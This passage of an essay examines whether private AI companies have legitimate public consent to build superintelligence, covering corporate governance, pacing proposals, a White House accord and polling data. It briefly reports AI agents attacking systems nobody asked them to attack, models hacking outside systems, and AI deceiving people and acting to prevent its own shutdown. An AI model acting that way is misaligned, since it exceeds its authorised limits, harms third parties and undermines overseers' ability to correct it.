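They give three reasons for democratising such judgements. First, humanity's survival is a shared project, so excluding anyone's view requires compelling arguments. Second, diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of individually more able people. Third, democratic control restrains frightened governments. For this last point, they cite a study of natural disasters which found that executives' use of more emergency provisions was associated with more deaths, after controlling for the disaster's severity.

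Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that concern for survival can weigh against giving everyone equal political power. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it or their generation, and he thought they would insist on one person, one vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would be desperate not to inherit a catastrophe, and would want to keep other political systems available in case one prevented catastrophes better.

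Porter and Gibbons see three weaknesses in democracy. Voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote rarely changes anything. For the same reason, they lose little by holding comforting but irrational beliefs. And politicians who want re-election prefer visible benefits now to protection later. Possible alternatives include giving better-informed citizens more power or choosing legislators by lottery. Porter and Gibbons would keep Rawls's other liberties and do not defend autocracy. They doubt only that democracy always minimises existential risk, and they leave open whether other considerations outweigh that doubt.

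Part of the dispute is about Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to voters who judge independently. The majority of 1,001 such voters will be right about 99.9% of the time if each has a 55% chance of being right, but less than 0.1% of the time if each has a 45% chance. Porter and Gibbons think it likely that most voters fall below 50% on many important issues, including existential risk. The theorem doesn't help either side much, because nobody can measure how often voters are right about superintelligence without already knowing the right answers, and people who follow the same news do not judge independently.

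It also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The size of the danger is one such question, and experts may well estimate it better than the public does. How much danger to accept in return for cures and wealth is largely a question of values, on which computer scientists have no special authority. Cremer and Kemp's case is much stronger on this second question, which is where the consent argument requires the public's agreement.

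Some of their evidence applies less well to superintelligence. They note that democracies prevent famines, but voters can see hunger and remove the government responsible, which they could not do after extinction. Public wariness about nuclear power and genetically modified crops is more relevant because it came before any global disaster.

Porter and Gibbons's diagnosis suits asteroid strikes better than superintelligence. They describe most existential risks as remote, improbable and complex. Superintelligence is complex, but its developers hope to build it soon, and many estimates of the danger are not small. Today's politicians could face the consequences themselves, although quick economic gains might still tempt them.

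As a remedy, they propose experimenting with different political systems and comparing the results. Since nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, they suggest judging each system by how well it promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. Such trials would probably take decades, so a country that accepted their argument would have a reason to postpone superintelligence until it knew which system to trust.

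Their argument does not entitle any company or government to proceed now, either. They would allow political inequality only if it benefited everyone, including those with less power. They also mention the danger that special interests will capture elected officials, which is a reason to distrust permission that a government grants after heavy lobbying.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on panels of randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts and deliberate. Cremer and Kemp would send policy recommendations to such panels and then wait for the wider public to approve them. Porter and Gibbons suspect that such panels would counter voters' ignorance better than other democratic reforms, but they think bodies that screened out especially ignorant or irrational citizens might do even better. Excluding these citizens might prevent some mistakes about superintelligence, but they would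 face the same risk as everyone else and would know that others had judged them unfit to decide about it.

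## Private companies as decision-makers and the charge of illegitimacy

A few companies are now deciding whether to build superintelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI choose what to train, how fast to proceed and what to release. Critics call this illegitimate, arguing that the people these companies endanger cannot authorise them, contest their decisions or remove them. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses the companies of talking about democracy while deploying dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people".

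### What the charge contains

The charge combines three complaints: the companies have no mandate, they are not accountable, and they have a conflict of interest. Answering one may not answer the others. A charity that built superintelligence with donated money would have no profits to protect, but it would still have no mandate. A government laboratory could have parliament's approval and still conceal its accidents.

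The complaint about the mandate is that nobody entitled to give permission has given it. It rests on the view, which Lazar defends, that power over other people needs proper authority as well as good aims. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri applies a similar standard to the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. He values such principles because people can read them, but argues that a community subject to the authority of AI systems should help write the systems' rules. Abiri is concerned with how AI behaves, while the complaint about superintelligence raises the earlier question of whether anyone should build it.

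Accountability concerns what people can do about a decision after it is made. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls a government private when the people under its power have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Anderson was writing about employers, who can give orders and punish disobedience. The comparison with AI companies is loose because they don't give the public orders. But the public is worse off than Anderson's workers in one respect, because workers can resign and the public has no similar way to escape an AI company's decisions.

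The people who judge whether a system is safe enough have a conflict of interest because they also gain from releasing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

### Who controls the decision inside the companies

Anthropic set out its voting rules in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. The two that matter most for control each consist of a single share with no claim on profits. The seven co-founders jointly hold the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders, holds the Class T share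 and uses it to elect a majority of the board. The public can buy Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic warns these buyers that they generally won't affect the outcome of a shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

When Anthropic filed, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat, so seven founders and four trustees could choose the entire board. Class A holders would have a say only if most of the founders could not agree on how to use the Class F share, in which case its vote would follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their conflict of interest, but they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

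The trust has a similar strength and weakness. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the share they control earns nothing. But the trustees elect their own successors and the trust's governing agreement isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026). In early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on a board of seven. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela and one elected by investors. Because Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, those three could have outvoted the trust's directors until it filled the vacancy.

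Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on certain conditions. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters in those two states have a slight, indirect influence over OpenAI that nobody else has.

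A board's legal powers can also prove weaker than they look. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned to the job within five days.

Google and Meta have no comparable nonprofit or trust. Their founders hold a class of stock with ten votes per share, which gives Larry Page and Sergey Brin control of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg control of Meta. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock.

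Investors have little cause to complain about any of this, because they can read the terms and invest elsewhere. Anthropic warns them in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they can weigh that warning against the likely profit. Other people bear the same risk, but nobody has offered them the profit or the chance to decline.

### What the companies' leaders concede

In an interview broadcast on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." According to Rogelberg, Amodei had just said that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and that this was one reason he had always supported regulation.

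Critics quote Amodei's reply as a confession. He did admit that the companies have no electoral mandate, but the head of Boeing has none either. The admission is damaging only if the decision to build superintelligence requires one, and Amodei did not say that it does.

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies made a broader concession in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By the end of the month it had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition pressed every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the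 technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

If the signatories are right, the charge slightly overstates each company's control. Each company decides whether to take part, but competition between them sets the pace, and no single company can change it much. This hardly makes the situation more legitimate, since nobody authorised the competition, but it does mean that replacing one chief executive with a more cautious one might achieve little. The signatories wanted society to be able to slow AI down, but they did not ask for a public decision on whether to go ahead.

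Amodei went further in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must improve AI models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up the creation of its successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

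His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

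Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier". Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI and said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion there in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models.

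Amodei mentions democracy briefly in the essay, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. But a say in how a technology is used comes after someone has built it. The consent argument requires that the public also be able to refuse superintelligence, which is much more power than setting rules for it.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. A law based on them would make the companies considerably more accountable, but it would do less about their lack of a mandate, because Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that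 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so Anthropic itself would judge the most important question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with barely any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### The White House accord

President Trump announced a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, between the publication of the two essays. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies would monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An independent auditor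 would assess those controls, and a committee of independent directors would receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixed any problems.

Three of the four layers are inside the company, and the company's shareholders or trustees choose the directors who make up the last one. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

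The signatories of the accord agreed on how to control their models, but nobody asked Congress or the voters whether companies should build superintelligence at all. A defender might say that the accord still supplies the missing mandate because an elected president looked at the industry and told it to carry on, but this overstates what the accord settled. It does leave room for later legislation. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

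Basu also describes a *New York Times* report, published on the same day, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls like those in the accord work only if executives act on the warnings they receive. But Altman also said that day that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

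### The critics

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) concentrates on the conflict of interest. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale, and Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit the company and would change if they got in its way. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues more generally that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned.

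Karpf's most useful criticism is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares with supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that supervisors have influence because the government can impose severe fines. He expects an evaluator paid a fifth as much as the engineer at the next desk to apply for a job at Anthropic eventually. He compares such evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

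Constantin notes that Anthropic's evaluators may publish what they find, so a company that ignored them would at least risk embarrassment. But embarrassment is a weak sanction when a rival is about to release a better model, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Heck was already asking for the government to have the power to block models. Karpf's narrower complaint, that Anthropic prefers rules that suit it, is harder to dismiss. According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar accusation when he called the essay a case for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic.

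The same suspicion surrounds Amodei's request for a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown is such an agreement. Constantin reports that Amodei asked governments only to permit the companies' safety talks; they would not have to take part. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Whatever the motive, talks without officials would worsen the legitimacy problem in one way, because a few companies that now compete over the pace would set it together in private. Amodei's second essay describes governments and industry working together on this step, which is an improvement.

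Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, focuses on accountability. She argues that private firms are making decisions of constitutional importance and that the people who live with the results have "no exit and no voice". She compares the firms to the East India Company, which collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people before the British Crown stepped in.

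One of Stanger's examples is a cautious decision by Anthropic, which chose in April 2026 not to release its most capable model and offered it to about 50 vetted partners instead. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that a single firm made the choice with no public deliberation and nobody to answer to. Even people who welcome the decision have to admit that Anthropic could equally have decided to release the model.

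Stanger also doubts overseers that companies create for themselves. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts, and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025 Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that a company keeps control of the remit and lifespan of a watchdog it sets up for itself. This applies well to the White House accord but less well to Anthropic's trust, which can replace most of the company's directors, a power that Facebook's board never had.

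Her remedy is a network of small AI systems run by libraries and other civic bodies, and a right for users to move their data between providers. A right to leave would give customers real power over a chatbot company, but it would not help someone threatened by a superintelligence beyond human control, because they would have nowhere to go.

Dario Amodei wrote on social media that the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI was a constant theme of his essays. Lovely (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that any such process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. Lovely dismisses company-run exercises in public input as little more than market research.

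Lovely also quotes a September CBS interview in which the reporter asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. Amodei worried that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could, and preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, which he said would be "the work of years". Lovely contrasts this with Amodei's earlier suggestion that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the technology would arrive before the joint governance. This is Lovely's best argument, because it uses only Amodei's own statements. The charge of illegitimacy does not depend on Lovely's prediction that no public would ever vote for the technology, because even a public that would approve it has a complaint if nobody asks.

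### The defence from free enterprise

In a free society people do not need permission to do what the law allows. Companies developed aeroplanes and mobile phones without holding referendums, and requiring public approval for every important invention would protect whatever already exists. Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), praised markets for letting people cooperate without first agreeing, whereas a political decision usually binds those who voted against it. On this view, AI companies continually earn their position from customers who choose to pay them and investors who choose to fund them, and Cooper's question to Amodei was the wrong one because elections are for choosing governments.

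Elected governments can also control the companies by taxing them, licensing them, blocking their products or taking them over. Rogelberg reports that 38 American states had adopted or enacted AI measures by late 2025. Stanger describes a voluntary arrangement that Trump set up in June 2026, which gives the government up to 30 days of early access to certain frontier models. If Congress has not imposed stricter rules, that is partly the choice of members who have a mandate and whom voters can punish for it. It would be odd to call the companies undemocratic for not restraining themselves more than Congress has asked them to.

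The defence ends with what would happen if a responsible company withdrew. Amodei writes that declining to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also holds that how dangerous AI is depends on who builds it and how. A careful company at the front can develop better safeguards and press its rivals to copy them. By that reasoning, closing Anthropic would make everyone less safe.

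### When the risk falls on people who are not customers

Friedman's theory includes an exception for effects on outsiders, which he called "neighbourhood effects". For example, a factory that pollutes a stream forces a worse bargain on everyone downstream. When nobody can feasibly charge or compensate for such effects, he accepted that the government may have a reason to step in, though he warned that government action has side effects of its own. Human extinction would be the largest possible neighbourhood effect. A consistent believer in free markets can therefore defend the sale of chatbots without accepting that a company may risk the lives of people who never dealt with it.

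The difference shows in what various people can do if they object.

| Person | What they can refuse | How they can object |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The product | Cancel, complain or sue |
| Employee | The job | Argue inside the company or resign |
| Public shareholder in Anthropic | The shares | Sell them, or cast a vote that rarely matters |
| American who uses no AI | Nothing | Vote for a different president or Congress |
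| Farmer in Malawi | Nothing | Appeal to her own government, which has little leverage |

The free-enterprise defence works well for customers, employees and shareholders, who all agreed to a deal they can leave. It has no answer of its own for the other two groups and relies on governments to protect them.

Congress's power to stop the companies is the best part of the defence, and it gives Americans real but incomplete protection. Congress has not necessarily approved of what the companies are doing just because it hasn't acted. It may be divided, badly informed or under pressure from donors. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. Companies that help to choose legislators cannot treat those legislators' inaction as independent permission. Voters also can't hold anyone responsible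 for decisions they don't know about. According to Stanger, the process that selects models for early government access is classified, and officials circulated its rules privately among a few companies.

Lawsuits, fines and new laws usually follow an injury, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. A company that wanted to build superintelligence could accept having to get a licence first, as private nuclear power companies do, without giving up its shareholders or its profits. The defence is therefore right that private ownership alone does not make the enterprise illegitimate, but the public has still not decided in advance whether to allow it.

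A farmer in Malawi has a stronger complaint than an American, since even a licence from Congress would come from a legislature she has no part in choosing.

The argument that abstaining hands the choice to others is the hardest to answer, because it may be true. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case, in which George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Some people think George should accept, and Williams was troubled by how easily utilitarians reached that answer. But even if George is right to accept, the people the weapons threaten have not agreed to anything. The argument can show that Anthropic's founders are not villains, and perhaps that they should carry on, but it cannot give them authority over anyone else.

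Whether a careful company reduces risk depends on what its involvement is compared with. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if only reckless companies build it, and an 8% risk if a careful company joins them and raises their standards. The careful company has then lowered everyone's risk by two percentage points. But this risk would be zero if nobody built superintelligence, and people have not consented to either level of risk. The careful company might even raise the risk by speeding up the race. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field", although he believes that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy.

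The argument was more persuasive when each company could assume that its rivals would never slow down. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed a slowdown within about a day of one another. They may not trust each other to slow down, but a law that applied equally to all of them would remove that problem, and Anthropic says it wants one. The companies could then justify haste only by pointing to rivals beyond the law's reach, above all in China.

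## What polls, ballots and the use of AI show about consent

AI companies would have a good answer to the charge of illegitimacy if the public had already agreed to superintelligence. Pollsters have asked thousands of Americans about it, towns have voted on the data centres that AI needs, and more than a billion people use AI. Most polls suggest that Americans oppose the way companies are now pursuing superintelligence, but the answers depend heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers. Voting on a data centre or subscribing to a chatbot does not show whether a person consents to superintelligence.

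### Polls about superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2025 Statement, released a poll alongside it. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a note that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought that nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controllable. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the two groups' combined share, 64%, and says that only 5% wanted development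 "as quickly as possible".

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he concluded from the 5% that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (reported by Hardin). Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes 16% of respondents as "bought in" to superhuman AI, because it counts people who would leave development to normal business processes. Another 16% were ambiguous, and a few fell into no group.

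The 64% is a sounder figure, but about half of those respondents would let companies build superintelligence once somebody had confirmed it was safe. They support the Statement's safety condition, but it is unclear whether they would also insist on public buy-in.

Three pollsters returned to the subject in 2026. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with AI's risks, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found majority support in both parties for the bill by Sanders and Casar, according to Common Dreams. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Bryson Gillette survey in which 61% of voters expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI.

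| Pollster | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for FLI | Sept–Oct 2025; 2,000 adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until confirmed safe; 16% through normal business or faster |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
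| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 66% standards; 21% ban |
| Data for Progress | Sept 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | Late Sept 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

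The Data for Progress question combined two measures, so voters who wanted a pause but not a permanent ban had to accept or reject both. The AI Policy Institute's seemingly inconsistent results are compatible, because a voter could reasonably want proof of control before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI and still prefer standards to a ban on everything more powerful than today's models.

### Polls about the pace of AI

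The large polling organisations more often ask about AI in general. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a sixth.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 and sample | Subject of the question | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Right pace, or keep it | Too slow, or speed up |
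|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 Jan; 1,005 registered voters | Pace of "the use of artificial intelligence" | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew | 17–23 Feb; adults | How fast AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 Sept; 2,051 adults | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 Sept; 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | 14% | 5% |
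| AP-NORC | 24–28 Sept; 2,140 adults | How fast AI technology in the US is developing | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 Oct; 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% | 21% | 1% |

In AP-NORC polling, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC selects its panel at random, so its results are a better guide to the whole population than surveys of people who volunteer online.

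In polls taken about a week apart, 12% of Americans told CBS that companies should stop, while 30% told Quinnipiac the same. Sampling methods may account for some of the gap, but Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful" systems and suggested a reason to wait. Many people will accept a stop that lasts until somebody has checked for danger, even if they would reject one with no stated purpose or end.

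Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it, but its share answering "too quickly" was almost the same as AP-NORC's. Most of those who chose "not sure" would apparently have otherwise called the pace about right, although the two polls were seven months apart. If so, some of the apparent satisfaction with the present pace is indecision.

None of these questions was about whether companies should build superintelligence. A person might think AI is moving too fast but welcome superintelligence in 2050, or be content with today's chatbots and never want it.

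### How wording changes the answers

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that poll results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they sample and when. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two 2025 polls that seem to contradict each other. When Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, Americans split almost evenly. When Pew asked whether they felt more concerned or excited about AI, far more chose concern. Second Raven repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they had different things in mind when they judged "AI".

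Questions about regulation produce the largest majorities. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of adults said it was important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. A much smaller majority, 58%, opposed companies building superintelligence in Bryson Gillette's poll. Regulation appeals both to people who want superintelligence made safe and to people who never want it built, so campaigners can't count all of the 86% as opponents of superintelligence.

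The AI Policy Institute's survey shows that support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute interprets the first result more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition, which seems right.

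In April 2023 YouGov split respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among those who read no arguments, 61% among those who read the case for a pause, and 60% among those who read both sides. The experiment concerned a short pause that few people had thought about, so it doesn't prove that opinions on superintelligence are equally steady. But it suggests that critics of these polls should pay more attention to the choices offered than to slanted introductions.

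In December 2025 Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most Americans also want their country to lead. Many people evidently want both caution and leadership, and neither poll shows how much of one they would give up for the other.

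### Agreement bias, knowledge and salience

People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, especially on unfamiliar subjects. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76% agreed that people needed to keep up with it. At least 42% therefore agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a journalist could report either one alone as public opinion.

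In a clearer case from FLI's poll, 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. Yet the most popular approach in that group was slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 52% supported that too, which means at least 4% endorsed two opposite policies. One remedy is to make people choose between opposing statements. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) used this method with 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 and still found more than eight in ten in favour of human oversight. But a forced choice is fair only if a sensible person might defend either statement.

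Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do, to test whether opposition to superintelligence comes from ignorance. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI never developed or delayed until confirmed safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz's design partly explains the gap. Respondents got credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so those who already believed alarming things about AI were more likely to score high.

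Other measures of knowledge show the opposite pattern. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, and RAND found that people more familiar with AI applications cared more about American leadership. But people can be familiar with a product without understanding the danger from its successors, so none of these results comes close to measuring the knowledge that informed consent would require.

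Most people also care more about other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39, although it had risen in importance faster than any other issue over the past year. These low rankings make it harder to treat an election as a decision about superintelligence.

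### Who pays for the poll

Sponsors can usually get a helpful result without falsifying anything, because they choose the question. TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, asked voters whether they agreed that a single national standard for AI was important, and included a reason for agreeing in the statement. TechNet's *New Poll* reports that 76% of voters prefer a single national policy. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, reports in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* that 59% opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

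A voter who wants a national law, and state laws until Congress passes it, could honestly give both answers. The AI Policy Institute offered that option, and 50% chose it. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

Most of the polls on superintelligence itself come from organisations worried about AI, so readers have good reason to discount them somewhat. The news organisations and universities in the second table have less at stake, and they too find majorities who think AI is moving too fast or should slow down, though they have asked less often about superintelligence. A pollster can also check for slant by asking respondents whether the survey seemed biased. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which quotes many hostile comments about AI, reports that respondents if anything suspected the survey of favouring AI.

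### Whom the public wants to decide

Some polls measure perceived legitimacy more directly by asking whom people trust with the decision. When FLI asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents favoured scientific organisations and government regulators. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among respondents who scored low on the knowledge quiz.

In the poll that Gold describes, voters of both parties agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll was commissioned by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, for his new organisation. Few people would side with billionaires over the public, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters would prefer a referendum to an expert regulator.

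Voters have little trust in AI companies or politicians. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reports that 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. These ratings would make it harder to present a vote in Congress as evidence of strong public buy-in.

### Opinion outside the United States

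Pollsters have asked about superintelligence far less often outside the United States. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group, and found that 60% favoured banning "smarter-than-human" AI. That is close to the American results, and the same doubts about sponsorship apply.

Opinion about AI seems much more favourable in China than in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's online sample in China leans towards urban and educated people, and the question was about products, so the 83% does not show that the Chinese public supports superintelligence.

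*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in China, Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This design can show which features people care about without asking them to agree with a slogan. But none of the proposals concerned whether to build superintelligence.

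### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on local measures to restrict the construction of data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

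Answering a poll takes little effort and decides nothing, whereas these voters helped decide what companies could build near them. The results are good evidence that people will use a power to refuse when they have one. They are much weaker evidence about views on superintelligence, because most opponents had other objections. Capital B lists concerns about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

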